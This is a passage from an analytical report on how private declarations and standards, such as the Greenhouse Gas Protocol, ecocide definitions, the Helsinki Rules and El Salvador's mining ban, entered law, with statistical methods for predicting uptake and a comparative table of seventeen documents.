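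Global Privacy Control expressed a narrower request than Do Not Track, in terms that a statute had already defined, so nobody had to negotiate the meaning of "tracking". That advantage came from existing law as much as from better drafting. The line of code can't explain the two signals' different outcomes. The dispute over defaults can't either, because some privacy-focused browsers send Global Privacy Control automatically and regulators have accepted that choosing such a browser counts as a choice.

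In 2023 a Berlin court ruled against LinkedIn for telling users that it did not respond to Do Not Track. The GDPR lets people object by automated means to the use of their data, and the court held that the signal could be a valid objection. This was only one lower court, but it gave the signal legal effect despite its vague meaning, because a statute already provided a right that the signal could be used to exercise. The ruling came too late to revive Do Not Track. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in early 2025 and pointed users to Global Privacy Control.

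## Environmental declarations and standards that became law

### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol in California

As well as enforcing a private browser signal, California has written a private method of counting greenhouse gases into its law. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of accounting standards for company emissions. The World Resources Institute, an environmental NGO, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a group of large companies, published its first edition in 2001. The Protocol sorts emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for example by burning fuel. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the company's value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of the product.

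The California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023), or SB 253, requires US companies that do business in the state and have revenues above $1 billion to report their emissions "in conformance with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol standards and guidance". The act names both organizations that wrote the Protocol and includes its three emissions scopes in the act's own definitions. A company must consult the Protocol to learn, for instance, how to count emissions from a joint venture, so the grade is a clear 4.

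The act does not specify an edition of the Protocol. One of its findings describes the Protocol as "developed and updated", which suggests a dynamic reference, but the state's air regulator seems to have been unsure. Carbon Accountable's consultation response quotes the regulator asking how to keep its rules aligned with outside standards as these "evolve". The act also allows the regulator, from 2033, to review the available standards every five years and switch to another globally recognised one.

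The act took three years to put into practice. According to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*, the regulator adopted its rules in February 2026 and withdrew them in June to move the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November. The final version took effect on 12 October (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026), less than a month before the first reports were due.

Business groups had meanwhile sued, arguing partly that the state was compelling them to speak. The federal appeals court for the region ruled on 9 November, the day before the deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead because accurate emissions data is useful to investors. The court found the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, likely unconstitutional. The ruling is preliminary,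 and a lower court must now decide whether the rest of the act can stand without Scope 3. If not, the whole reporting requirement will probably be suspended for now.

Companies rarely know their suppliers' emissions, so the Protocol lets them estimate Scope 3 emissions from industry averages and other generic data. The act took this approach from the Protocol and expressly accepts such estimates. They make voluntary reporting possible, but the judges thought they were not accurate enough to justify forcing companies to publish them. Pankaj Bhatia said in a statement for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol that, on average, more than 70% of a company's emissions arise along its value chain. On that figure, the paused requirement covers most of what the Protocol was designed to count. A database of uptake should therefore give the Protocol two entries for California, a 4 in force for Scopes 1 and 2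 and a 4 on hold for Scope 3.

### Ecocide in Belgium and the EU

The biologist Arthur Galston used the word "ecocide" in 1970 to condemn the American use of herbicides in the Vietnam War. Half a century later, a campaign group asked twelve lawyers to define it as a crime. Their definition, in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), was meant for the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Parliamentarians from Sweden's governing parties had requested the panel, according to Stop Ecocide International's *An historic moment* (2021), but no government controlled the wording.

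Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding the crime to the treaty in 2024. Such a change needs the support of two-thirds of the member states. Belgium needed only a majority in its own parliament, which voted for a new criminal code, including a crime of ecocide, in February 2024. The EU revised its directive on environmental crime the same spring. Verfassungsblog's *Ecocide à la Bruxelloise* (2024) compares both with the panel's text:

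| | Panel's definition, 2021 | Belgium's Article 94 | EU directive of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | "Unlawful or wanton" | Unlawful, and in breach of federal law or a binding international instrument, unless committed outside Belgium | Unlawful, including acts under a permit obtained by fraud |
| Damage | Severe, and either widespread or long-term | Severe, widespread and long-term | Widespread and substantial, and either irreversible or long-lasting |
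| State of mind | Knowing that such damage is substantially likely | Acting deliberately, knowing that the act causes such damage | Intent, or serious negligence for some offences |
| Must the damage happen? | No | Yes | Yes |

Belgium kept the name "ecocide", the idea of a crime that applies in peacetime as well as in war, and the three tests of damage, but narrowed nearly everything else. It requires damage to meet all three tests, which the panel had rejected because it would exclude harm that is severe and lasting but local. Belgium also dropped the word "wanton", which was meant to cover reckless projects that broke no law. A Belgian prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knew the damage would follow, which Verfassungsblog expects to be nearly impossible.

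The restriction to federal law may matter most, because Belgium's three regions make most of its environmental law and breaches of regional rules do not count. Within Belgium, the crime therefore covers little more than the Belgian part of the North Sea and matters such as radioactive waste.

A researcher who had only the final article could not tell where it came from. The Rome Statute already made it a war crime to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment, and the panel had borrowed those terms so that its definition would sound familiar. Belgium returned to the older formula when it changed "or" back to "and". Text matching would therefore link the article to the treaty at least as strongly as to the panel's definition.

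In December 2021 Samuel Cogolati, a Green member of Belgium's parliament, introduced a bill that directly translated the panel's definition. The government's experts then drafted a version that kept "unlawful or wanton" and the knowledge of a real likelihood of damage, but replaced another "or" with "and". The drafts show that the governing coalition later removed "wanton" and the likelihood test. *The art of the possible* (Verbeek, 2026), a thesis based on interviews, also attributes the final definition to the country's political establishment.

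Belgium's interest in ecocide came before the panel. Cogolati had called for a law in 2020, and in October that year, a month before the panel was convened, the coalition agreement promised to look into one. The panel's definition influenced how Belgium worded the crime, but it can't be why Belgium wanted one.

Cogolati's bill would have scored a 3. Article 94 scores a 2 because negotiators rewrote most of the clause. Article 94 defines several of its terms, and its score would rise to 3 if those definitions closely matched the panel's definitions of "severe" or "widespread".

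The EU directive scores 0 on a strict reading of the scale. Stop Ecocide International's *Belgium's ecocide law enters into force* notes that the directive's recitals mention conduct "comparable to ecocide", but they do not name the panel's document, and the word is fifty years older than the panel. Yet according to Verfassungsblog, the directive is closer to what campaigners wanted than the Belgian crime, since it defines unlawfulness more generously and punishes some negligence. Relying on the word would overstate uptake in France, where the climate law of August 2021 has an offence called ecocide but the drafters did not take account of the panel's definition.

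Belgium's new criminal code took effect on 1 September 2026, according to EMN Belgium's *New Criminal Code enters into force in Belgium*. It punishes ecocide with up to 20 years in prison. The regions must still align their laws with the EU directive, and doing so could close part of the gap.

### The Helsinki Rules on rivers

The panel's definition entered a statute in less than three years. The Helsinki Rules on the Uses of the Waters of International Rivers, which are unrelated to the medical Declaration of Helsinki, took 31 years to enter a treaty text, and the treaty bound no one for another 17 years.

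The International Law Association, a private society of lawyers founded in 1873, adopted the Helsinki Rules in 1966. Their core principle is that each country that shares a river is entitled to "a reasonable and equitable share" of the beneficial uses of the water. The Rules list eleven factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the climate, past use, the population that depends on the river and the cost of alternatives.

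In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the Assembly elects, to study the law of international watercourses. After several rapporteurs, reports and rounds of government comment, the commission finished its draft articles in 1994. The Assembly adopted the Watercourses Convention in May 1997 by 103 votes to 3. Burundi, China and Turkey voted against it. China and Turkey control the upper reaches of several disputed rivers. The convention needed 35 ratifications and entered into force in August 2014.

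The principle alone would be poor evidence of uptake, because the US Supreme Court had been dividing rivers fairly between American states since the early twentieth century, and several arbitrations and treaties had used similar ideas. The wording is better evidence, because both texts contain the same 23-word sentence on how to weigh the factors against one another, and the next sentence differs only slightly. This earns a 3. The two sentences are general enough to suit many subjects, but it is hard to believe that two groups of lawyers wrote them independently for the same list of factors about the same kind of dispute.

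Governments changed the parts of the Rules they did not like. The Rules covered the whole drainage basin, including the land that feeds a river, and some states feared that this would give neighbours a say over their territory, so the convention covers the "watercourse" instead. The convention also gives countries a separate duty to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to their neighbours, whereas the Rules treated the risk of substantial injury as one of the eleven factors.

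The Rules were useful long before 2014. A 1995 treaty among southern African states mentions them in its preamble, and that mention scores a 1. In 2018 India's Supreme Court drew on them when it divided the Cauvery river between Indian states, although the lawyers had written them for countries. In 2004 the association replaced the Rules with a longer set adopted in Berlin, but the convention did not change.

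It's less clear how much the association's work changed the outcome. Countries that share rivers would have needed some treaty, and the commission would have found the principle of fair shares in earlier cases. The Rules probably saved the commission time by turning scattered cases into numbered articles that governments could argue about. That contribution was modest, which explains why a private text could survive 31 years of negotiation, since few states had a reason to object to a sentence about weighing factors.

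### El Salvador's mining ban

On 6 February 2017 the Catholic archbishop of San Salvador, José Luis Escobar Alas, went beyond a declaration and brought El Salvador's Legislative Assembly a finished bill to ban metal mining. The Assembly passed a ban seven weeks later, on 29 March, with 69 of 84 votes. *Decreto N° 639* prohibits exploration, extraction and processing, both in open pits and underground, and the use of cyanide and mercury in mining. It gave small-scale miners two years to find other work.

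The bill that the archbishop presented grew out of an earlier campaign by the National Roundtable against Metallic Mining, a coalition of social, environmental and religious groups known as the Mesa. The Mesa gave deputies a 72-article draft in 2006, but the Assembly never discussed it. The Mesa tried again in 2013 with a five-article draft, as Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2006-2017 The Mesa Nacional drafts and proposes Legislative Bans on Metallic Mining* recounts. Experts and lawyers at the Jesuit-run Central American University then used those drafts to write the bill.

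The longest passage that the Mesa's 2013 draft, *Ley especial para la prohibicion de la mineria metalica en El Salvador* (2013), shares with the decree is 24 words restating the constitutional duty to protect natural resources. The next longest are a 23-word citation of the old mining law, another paraphrase of the constitution, and the stock clause on when a law takes effect. The two documents would easily pass the ten-word filter, but none of these matches is evidence that the Assembly used the Mesa's text. The decree does share the draft's substance, a total ban that also cancels pending applications. No other country had such a ban, so the idea is distinctive enough for a 2.

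The university's bill scores higher. According to Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2017 El Salvador passes Legislative Ban on Metallic Mining*, it became law with some amendments, which supports at least a 3. A 5 would require a line-by-line comparison showing that the amendments left every provision in place. The decree does not mention the church, the bishops' earlier statements or *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, so on that evidence they all get a 0. The only campaign-era study the decree names is the environment ministry's 2011 assessment of mining, a state document, which gets a 1 because it appears in a recital.

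Other people therefore supplied the idea, most of the drafting and the technical case, and the church contributed by getting the bill passed. Conservative parties had kept earlier proposals from advancing, as Fox News' *Catholic Church in El Salvador calls for mining ban* reported at the time. On 9 March the archbishop led a march to the Assembly, where the organisers delivered more than 30,000 signatures. Legal Cultures of the Subsoil's *2017 Archbishop leads march to Legislative Assembly* counts 2,000 marchers and calls the rally a turning point, while London Mining Network's *Celebrations with warning signs on the first anniversary* (2018) counts over 6,000.

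In *Mining Governance in El Salvador and Honduras*, Bebbington (2019) also treats the church as the critical factor, and quotes a commentator who thought that right-wing parties could not risk opposing it. The commentator was close to both the church's leadership and the ministry, so this view may slightly overstate the church's influence. Johnny Wright Sol, a conservative deputy who helped persuade party colleagues, credited arguments about water and climate change.

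The timing makes the church's role hard to isolate. The bishops had publicly opposed mining since 2007 and had demanded a ban in 2011, without getting one. Government lawyers had warned that a ban would endanger El Salvador's defence against a mining company's claim before an international tribunal. The tribunal dismissed the claim in October 2016, four months before the archbishop's visit, so his bill arrived soon after that reason to wait had gone. Montoya (2022), in *Post-extractive juridification*, also cites electoral calculation and the business elite's small investment in mining.

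Honduras offers a rough comparison. In July 2004 a cardinal and 150 representatives of communities and NGOs took a mining reform proposal to Congress, a move that Bebbington considers very similar. The proposal won a suspension of new concessions, but Honduran politicians and business families had invested in mining, and a new law reopened the sector in 2013. The two countries differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that church backing was enough to pass a ban only where nobody powerful stood to lose much.

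The Salvadoran ban on metal mining lasted less than eight years. In December 2024 the Assembly lifted it by 57 votes to 3 at President Nayib Bukele's request, although the archbishop had asked him not to (ABC News, *El Salvador's Congress approves ending ban on metals mining*). The new law bans mercury but not cyanide (Arévalo-Ayala, Funes and Pablo-Cea, 2025, *El Salvador revives metallic mining risks*).

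In March 2025 the same archbishop returned to the Assembly to seek repeal of the new law, bringing about five times as many signatures as in 2017 (El Salvador Now, *Catholic Church submits 150000 signatures to Assembly*, 2025). Weeks later the petition was still missing from the list of correspondence for committees, according to El Salvador Now's *Assembly Ignores Church’s Proposal to Repeal Mining Law* (2025). The church still spoke out and had supporters, but it no longer faced several parties competing for votes, as it had in 2017. By 2024 the president's side had no need to fear losing a vote.

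Central America's bishops issued another message against mining in November 2026, which Diario Co Latino reported in *La casa común se debe defender de la minería extractivista* (2026). The next day, the newspaper published *Yo no voté a favor de la minería; mi partido votó* (2026), an interview with Reynaldo Cardoza, one of the deputies who had sponsored the ban in 2017. Cardoza favoured repealing the new mining law and said that his party, not he, had voted for it.

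### The Earth Charter

The Earth Charter has far more endorsements than any of these documents but has led to much less law. In 1987, the Brundtland commission called for a new charter on sustainable development, but governments could not agree on one before the Rio summit of 1992. Maurice Strong, who had run the summit, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the former Soviet leader, restarted the project outside government. An international commission approved the text in 2000 after years of consultation. The charter has 16 main principles on respect for life, ecological protection, social justice, and democracy and peace.

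Thousands of organisations have since endorsed the Charter, including universities, cities and religious groups. UNESCO's member states recognised it in 2003 as an important ethical framework, and the conservation union IUCN endorsed it the following year. These endorsements created no legal obligations. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor marks signed declarations as "approved", which would hide the difference between endorsement and binding law.

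The best candidate for a counterexample is the Johannesburg Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN summit on sustainable development in 2002. It declares "our responsibility to one another, to the greater community of life and to" their children. The Charter's preamble uses the same words but ends with future generations instead. The shared 13-word phrase is unusual enough to make copying very likely. But the Johannesburg Declaration is itself soft law, so the match does not count on the uptake scale.

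Laws that contain similar ideas are weaker candidates. Many statutes passed after 2000 call for a precautionary approach where knowledge is limited, as the Charter does, but the Rio Declaration and the EU's Maastricht Treaty had both adopted precaution in 1992, and drafters would be more likely to draw on them. Because so many cities support the Charter, it probably appears by name in an ordinance or a school curriculum somewhere, which might earn a score of 1 or occasionally more. But despite its many supporters, no prominent statute or treaty requires anyone to comply with it.

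The drafters had not expected the Charter to serve as a statute. As a legal companion to it, IUCN prepared a separate draft treaty on environment and development, with duties and procedures. Governments have not adopted that either, which suggests that vague language was not the only obstacle to the Charter's uptake into law. Another obstacle was that too few governments wanted a general treaty on the environment.

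### Measurable standards and moral declarations

The Charter's second principle calls for care of the community of life "with understanding, compassion, and love", and a regulator could not tell whether an oil company had complied. Companies using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol report their emissions in tonnes, which an outside auditor can check, and under the Californian act a company that fails to report them can be fined up to $500,000 a year. By 2023 many large companies were already using the Protocol, so legislators could see that it worked, whereas endorsing the Charter had required no comparable practice.

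The Protocol requires less, though. A company that doubles its emissions still complies with the Californian act if it reports them accurately. El Salvador's ban stopped an entire industry, based on a moral and scientific argument that nobody had expressed as a metric. A standards body can tell a government how to measure something, but someone else usually has to persuade the government to measure it.

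Moral declarations do part of that persuading, which the uptake scale doesn't measure. When the archbishop asked for the mining ban, he told the pope that the request was "in complete agreement" with *Laudato Si'*, according to America Magazine (2017). Bebbington lists the encyclical among the reasons opposing the church had become so damaging. Its score of 0 is correct because none of its text or authority appears in the decree, but a history of the ban would be incomplete without it. The World Council of Churches' call for a sustainable society may be a similar case.

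A researcher could test the influence of *Laudato Si'* by counting how often Salvadoran deputies used religious arguments about mining before and after 2015, and comparing the results with those for deputies in a country where the bishops stayed silent. Polls could show whether churchgoers changed their minds more than other people did. For documents that influence law through courts, as the Helsinki Rules did in India, a researcher could examine the reasoning in judgments.

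Public support is not always enough to get a measure into law or keep it there. On the day El Salvador's Assembly lifted the mining ban, the Central American University published a poll in which only 23% of respondents thought mining was appropriate for the country, according to CISPES's *Despite popular opposition, Bukele-aligned legislature overturns historic mining ban*.

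## Which features predicted uptake

The Salvadoran mining ban had several possible causes, and one case isn't enough to separate them. Researchers can do that with a statistical model, but only if they have data on many documents, including those that no law took up.

### A model of uptake by year

The standard tool is a discrete-time hazard model, in which h is the hazard, or yearly chance, of uptake in one jurisdiction:

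log( h / (1 − h) ) = α(age) + β × D + γ × J + δ(year)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of uptake, so the effects on the right can be added without pushing h below 0 or above 1. The term α(age) is the starting level for a document of a given age, since uptake may be more common three years after publication than thirty. D stands for features of the document, such as law-ready wording, and β for how much they matter. J stands for features of the jurisdiction in that year, such as whether a bill on the subject is pending, and γ for how much they matter. The last term accounts for anything that affected every document in the same year, such as a scandal.

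If a document without law-ready wording has a 1% chance of uptake each year and β is 1.5, law-ready wording multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and raises the yearly chance to 4.3%. Over ten years, the chance of uptake is about 10% without the wording and 36% with it.

Some features may predict uptake only in combination. For example, law-ready wording might make no difference unless a bill is pending. To test this, the researcher adds the product of the two features to the model, with its own coefficient.

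The data need one row for each combination of document, jurisdiction and year, with no further rows for a jurisdiction once it has taken up that document. Jansa and colleagues arranged their 12 policies this way and got more than 5,700 rows. But a declaration that 50 states ignore for ten years adds 500 rows and only one example of wording. The margin of error on β therefore has to reflect the number of documents rather than rows.

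### Six successes among sixty documents

Suppose a researcher has 60 documents, of which 20 have law-ready wording. Laws took up 4 of those 20 and 2 of the other 40, so the rates are 20% and 5%. A fourfold difference looks convincing. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that at least four of the six successes would fall among the law-ready documents if wording made no difference:

p = [C(20,4) × C(40,2) + C(20,5) × C(40,1) + C(20,6)] / C(60,6) = 4,438,020 / 50,063,860 ≈ 0.09

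Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one study in eleven, more often than the usual limit of one in twenty. The test is one-sided, so it is fair only if the researcher predicted, before seeing the results, that law-ready wording would help.

Wording may still matter, because the sample is too small to distinguish a slight disadvantage from a large advantage. The odds of uptake are 4.75 times as high for law-ready documents, but by a standard approximation the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 29. One more success among the law-ready documents would lower p to 0.04, and one fewer would raise it to 0.20, so a single disputed grade could change the conclusion. With twice as many documents and the same uptake rates, p would be about 0.01.

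A common rule of thumb is to have about ten successes for each feature in the model. Six successes are too few for one feature, let alone seven. Splitting the 60 documents into 600 yearly rows would not add more successes.

Qualitative comparative analysis can help when there are few cases but the researcher knows each one well. The researcher groups cases by their combination of features and looks for combinations that reliably go with success. Suppose five of the 20 law-ready documents appeared while a bill was pending, and these five include all four law-ready successes. The combination of wording and timing then has a consistency of 80%, because four of the five succeeded, and a coverage of 67%, because it accounts for four of the six successes. These figures are more informative than an average effect of wording across all 20 documents.

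The method has no margin of error, though, and one miscoded case can change the result. Seven yes/no features allow 128 combinations, most of which would have no cases. The method works best with three or four features that the researcher chose in advance.

### Studies of policies and legislatures

No published study seems to have fitted a model that predicts the uptake of principles documents from their features. The closest research is on policies that spread between US states and on bills that interest groups write for legislators to introduce.

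In *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, Makse and Volden used 27 criminal justice policies from 1973 to 2002 to study whether a policy's characteristics affect its spread. They took the characteristics from Everett Rogers, a scholar of how innovations spread. *Policy diffusion* lists the five as relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability (whether adopters can try the innovation first) and observability (whether others can see the results). Makse and Volden found that a policy's advantage over its predecessor, its complexity and its compatibility with past practice all affected how likely it was to be adopted. The attributes also affected how much learning and geography influenced the spread.

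These attributes fit some soft law documents better than others. A coder could score the Greenhouse Gas Protocol on all five, since companies had used it for years before California required it. A declaration that calls for fairness is simple and compatible with almost anything, so complexity and compatibility would hardly distinguish it from competing documents. Its relative advantage is almost impossible to score, because the declaration doesn't specify what would change.

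Plausible predictors of uptake may predict little when tested on new cases, as Connor and Clauset (2018) found in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*. They studied 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which became national, and tried to predict which ones would from 40 features, including the subject, the era, and the wealth and ideology of the first states to adopt. Their model was right 57.3% of the time on policies it had not seen, compared with 52.3% for guessing that every policy would fail. A model using only the five most important features did no better than chance. None of the 40 features described a policy's wording, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of drafting.

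Predictors can also change over time. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, fitted a hazard model to 602 state policies. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the best predictor of adoption was whether nearby states had already adopted the policy. Since 2000, it has been whether politically similar states had, with shared party control mattering most. In the last two decades, but not before, states also became more likely to pass laws aligned with a party after it gained full control of their government. An estimate from the 1980s may therefore be a poor predictor of uptake for a document published now, especially one that voters associate with a party.

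### Who uses model bills

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examined which legislators rely on text from outside. The bills came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators draft model laws together. An internal ALEC document listed 231 enactments in 1995. The analysis compared 49 states, leaving out Kentucky because its legislature did not meet that year.

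States whose legislators spent a smaller share of their time on policy passed more ALEC bills. The model predicts 14 enactments at the smallest share and about two at the largest, while the median state passed three. More conservative states also passed more, with a predicted eight bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. The gap between the least and most professional legislatures was eleven bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal, though the three-bill gap could be due to chance.

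Hertel-Fernandez found a similar pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. ALEC bills made up a predicted 17% of the legislation sponsored by members with no committee leadership post and 7% of that sponsored by members with three or more.

The data cover only one year and come from ALEC, which had some reason to exaggerate. Hertel-Fernandez checked the list against legislation in the ten states and matched nearly all of it. A bigger problem is that the study has no similar organisation on the left to compare with ALEC, so it can't show whether understaffed legislators rely on outside text in general or on ALEC in particular.

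Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, extended the search to 1995–2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 bills from nearly 1,000 leaked proposals and enacted 1,573 of them, or about 15%. Such bills were again more common where legislatures had few staff, short sessions and part-time members. They made up about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of those enacted, so a bill based on a model was no more likely than other bills to pass once introduced. The ready-made text seems to have helped mainly in getting bills introduced.

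Findings differ on whether a lack of resources drives the practice. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports a study by Mary Kroeger in which legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be true if senior legislators introduce more bills of every kind, so that they introduce more ALEC bills but these make up a smaller share of their total.

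Jansa and colleagues modelled adoption as well as copying. Six of their 12 policies had a model bill, written by groups including ALEC, a gay and lesbian education network and a tobacco company. States were more likely to adopt those six, although earlier adoption by a neighbouring state had about three times as large an effect. Laws on the six policies also resembled earlier adopters' laws more closely, by roughly nine points out of 100. More professional legislatures rewrote more of the text. The predicted similarity score was about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least professional.

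The result for professionalism is firmer than the result for model bills because it compares 50 legislatures. The result for model bills compares only six policies with six others, regardless of how many rows the data contain. When the researchers allowed for differences between policies, the effect of model bills on copying was no longer statistically significant.

Copying can also spread mistakes. Jansa and colleagues cite a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

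These findings carry over best to standards and model codes, which also offer finished text. ALEC also provides research help, expert witnesses and subsidised conferences, so the text may explain only part of the uptake of its model bills. For principles documents, the effect of staffing might even be reversed, because a busy part-time legislator can introduce a model bill in an afternoon, but turning "be transparent" into a statute takes lawyers and months of work. Lack of staff can't explain why the Canadian privacy act used the code's wording, since Parliament kept it to preserve a bargain.

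### How churches influence policy

Researchers explain church influence in several ways. In one explanation, religious voters demand certain policies and parties respond. In another, a church delivers votes to a party in exchange for legislation. A third applies to new democracies, where politicians whom a church once sheltered from a dictatorship help it in return once they hold office.

Grzymala-Busse (2016), in *Weapons of the Meek*, argues that all three overlook the most effective channel, direct access to policymaking. A church has this access if it sits on joint commissions with parliament, vets appointments, takes part in formal consultation or runs a sector such as schools. Governments dislike sharing power, so they grant this access only when they fear for their survival and need a church that the public sees as speaking for the nation. Ireland's new government was in that position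 in the 1920s, and a future archbishop of Dublin later helped draft the article on religion in the country's 1937 constitution.

Grzymala-Busse scored churches' political influence in 29 mostly Christian democracies on five subjects: abortion, divorce, education, same-sex marriage and stem cell research. On each subject, a church earned one point if politicians adopted its language and another if policy followed its teaching, for a maximum of 10. The Philippines scored 9, Ireland 8, Italy 4 and France 0. In every country, most people opposed religious influence on politics, so popular demand is a weak explanation for the churches' influence.

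In the fullest model, which covers 24 countries, access is associated with 2.2 more points of influence. An alliance with a party makes almost no difference, though the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way. Part of the link between access and influence comes from how the two are measured, because a church that runs state-funded schools counts as having access, and state funding for church schools also counts towards its score on education.

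The study measures the influence of churches, not of their documents. A bishop who helps draft a constitution doesn't need a declaration, and such access works partly because it is hidden. A study that starts from published texts will therefore tend to miss church influence where it is strongest. The theory does help explain why *Donum vitae* had such different results across Catholic countries. It also fits Italy's modest score, because the Italian church never gained this kind of access. Italy's 2004 law on assisted reproduction came a decade after the collapse of the Christian Democrats, the church's old allies.

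El Salvador, which is not among the 29 countries, fits the theory less well. The archbishop campaigned in public, which is a weak method according to the theory, but he avoided tying the church to a single party, in line with the theory's recommendations. *A Moral Nudge?*, on religious advocacy in US foreign policy, fits the case better. It finds that moral arguments succeeded when people agreed on what was moral and there was no serious security argument against them. El Salvador's ban passed only after the government's lawyers had lost their main argument for waiting.

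### Seventeen documents compared

The next table rates documents from medicine, privacy and environmental law on seven features. A duty is precise if an outsider could tell whether someone had complied. Text is law-ready if lawmakers could copy or cite it in a statute without rewriting it. Industry consent means that those who would have to comply, usually companies but sometimes doctors or states, mostly accepted the document. A maintained document has a body that revises it. A document was ready at an opening if it existed when lawmakers or regulators were already working on the subject. A hook is an existing legal duty, approval or payment to which somebody could attach the document. A question mark means the evidence is inconclusive.

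| Document | Precise duties | Law-ready text | Officials among drafters | Industry consent | Maintained | Ready at an opening | Existing hook | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian privacy code | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| Declaration of Helsinki | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5, conditional |
| Neurologists' 2010 guideline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
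| Global Privacy Control | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | ? | No | 4 |
| Helsinki Rules on rivers | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Salvadoran mining bill, 2017 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | 3 or more |
| The Mesa's mining draft, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | 2 |
| Ecocide definition | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | No | 2 |
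| *Donum vitae* | Yes | No | No | ? | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Harvard report on brain death | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Asilomar recommendations | Yes | Partly | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2, conditional |
| Declaration of Istanbul | Partly | Partly | ? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2, doubtful |
| Five rights for children | No | No | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | No | 2 |
| Do Not Track | No | No | ? | No | No | No | No | 2 |
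| Earth Charter | No | No | No | ? | No | No | No | 0 or 1 |
| IUCN's draft treaty | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | No | No | 0 |

The table is only descriptive because these cases are not a random sample. Fifteen of the 17 documents score at least 2. Even in a random sample with independent features, testing seven features at the usual 5% threshold would give about a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

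The ratings are judgements made with hindsight. The Canadian code looks ready to serve as law largely because Parliament reproduced it in a statute, yet the appeal court complained that parts of it offered little guidance. In a proper study, coders would rate each document without knowing whether it was later taken up into law.

Dividing the documents at grade 3, where laws begin to copy or cite the text, gives these counts of "yes":

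| Feature | Grade 3 or more (7 documents) | Grade 2 or less (10 documents) | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duties | 4 | 6 | The text |
| Law-ready text | 7 | 3 | The text |
| Officials among drafters | 1 | 1 | The author |
| Industry consent | 2, and 4 partly | 2, and 1 partly | Mostly the setting |
| Maintained | 6 | 2 | The author |
| Ready at an opening | 6 | 5 | The setting |
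| Existing hook | 3 | 2 | The setting |

**Precise duties** were about as common among the less successful documents as among the more successful ones. All three documents without any precise duty scored 2 or below, so some precision may be necessary. But vagueness can also be useful, as with the Canadian code's exceptions to consent.

**Law-ready text** was one of the clearest predictors of uptake, but the grading scale exaggerates the difference it made. A law can hardly copy or cite a document that has no usable text, so documents like the Harvard report will tend to score no higher than 2, however much they change the law. IUCN's draft treaty shows that finished clauses are not enough to ensure uptake.

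**Officials among the drafters** can't be judged from two clear cases. The OECD guidelines and other state documents would provide a better test.

**Industry consent** was at least partial for six of the seven more successful documents. Do Not Track failed partly because it lacked this consent, and the signal only worked if advertisers cooperated. The Salvadoran ban succeeded without industry consent, so uptake may depend instead on whether the objectors have power, which varies by country.

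**Maintenance** predicts uptake almost as well as law-ready text does, but either could cause the other. Once a law cites a standard, its publisher has more reason to revise it and often more income to do so. Revision can also put uptake at risk, as with the Declaration of Helsinki's placebo rules.

**Readiness at an opening** is almost a precondition for uptake, since no legislature can use a document that doesn't exist yet. To test whether readiness predicts uptake, the researcher must identify openings from outside events, such as a court ruling or a consultation, not from the uptake itself. That is why the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has a question mark. The Harvard report shows that a document can also create its own opening, since states began to legislate on brain death after it appeared.

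**Existing legal authority** made little difference to the grade, but in four of the five cases it let agencies act without waiting for a new statute. These cases included the Philippine order on transplants and the American rules on recombinant DNA.

### Separating the text from its setting

The combination of law-ready text and readiness at an opening predicted uptake better than either feature alone. Seven documents had both, and six of them reached grade 3 or higher. The exception is the ecocide definition, which Belgian negotiators rewrote. Six documents had only one of the two features in full, and none of them scored above grade 2. Qualitative comparative analysis looks for patterns of this kind, but this one rests on 13 documents and on a scale that favours finished text.

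The table can't separate the effect of law-ready text from that of maintenance, because seven of the eight maintained documents are also law-ready. Both features are typical of standards bodies and professional societies, which also have permanent staff, a technical subject and members who will have to follow the rules, and any of these could be the real cause of uptake. The three law-ready documents that nobody maintains might have helped separate the two effects, but all three are campaign texts, and two concern the same Salvadoran ban.

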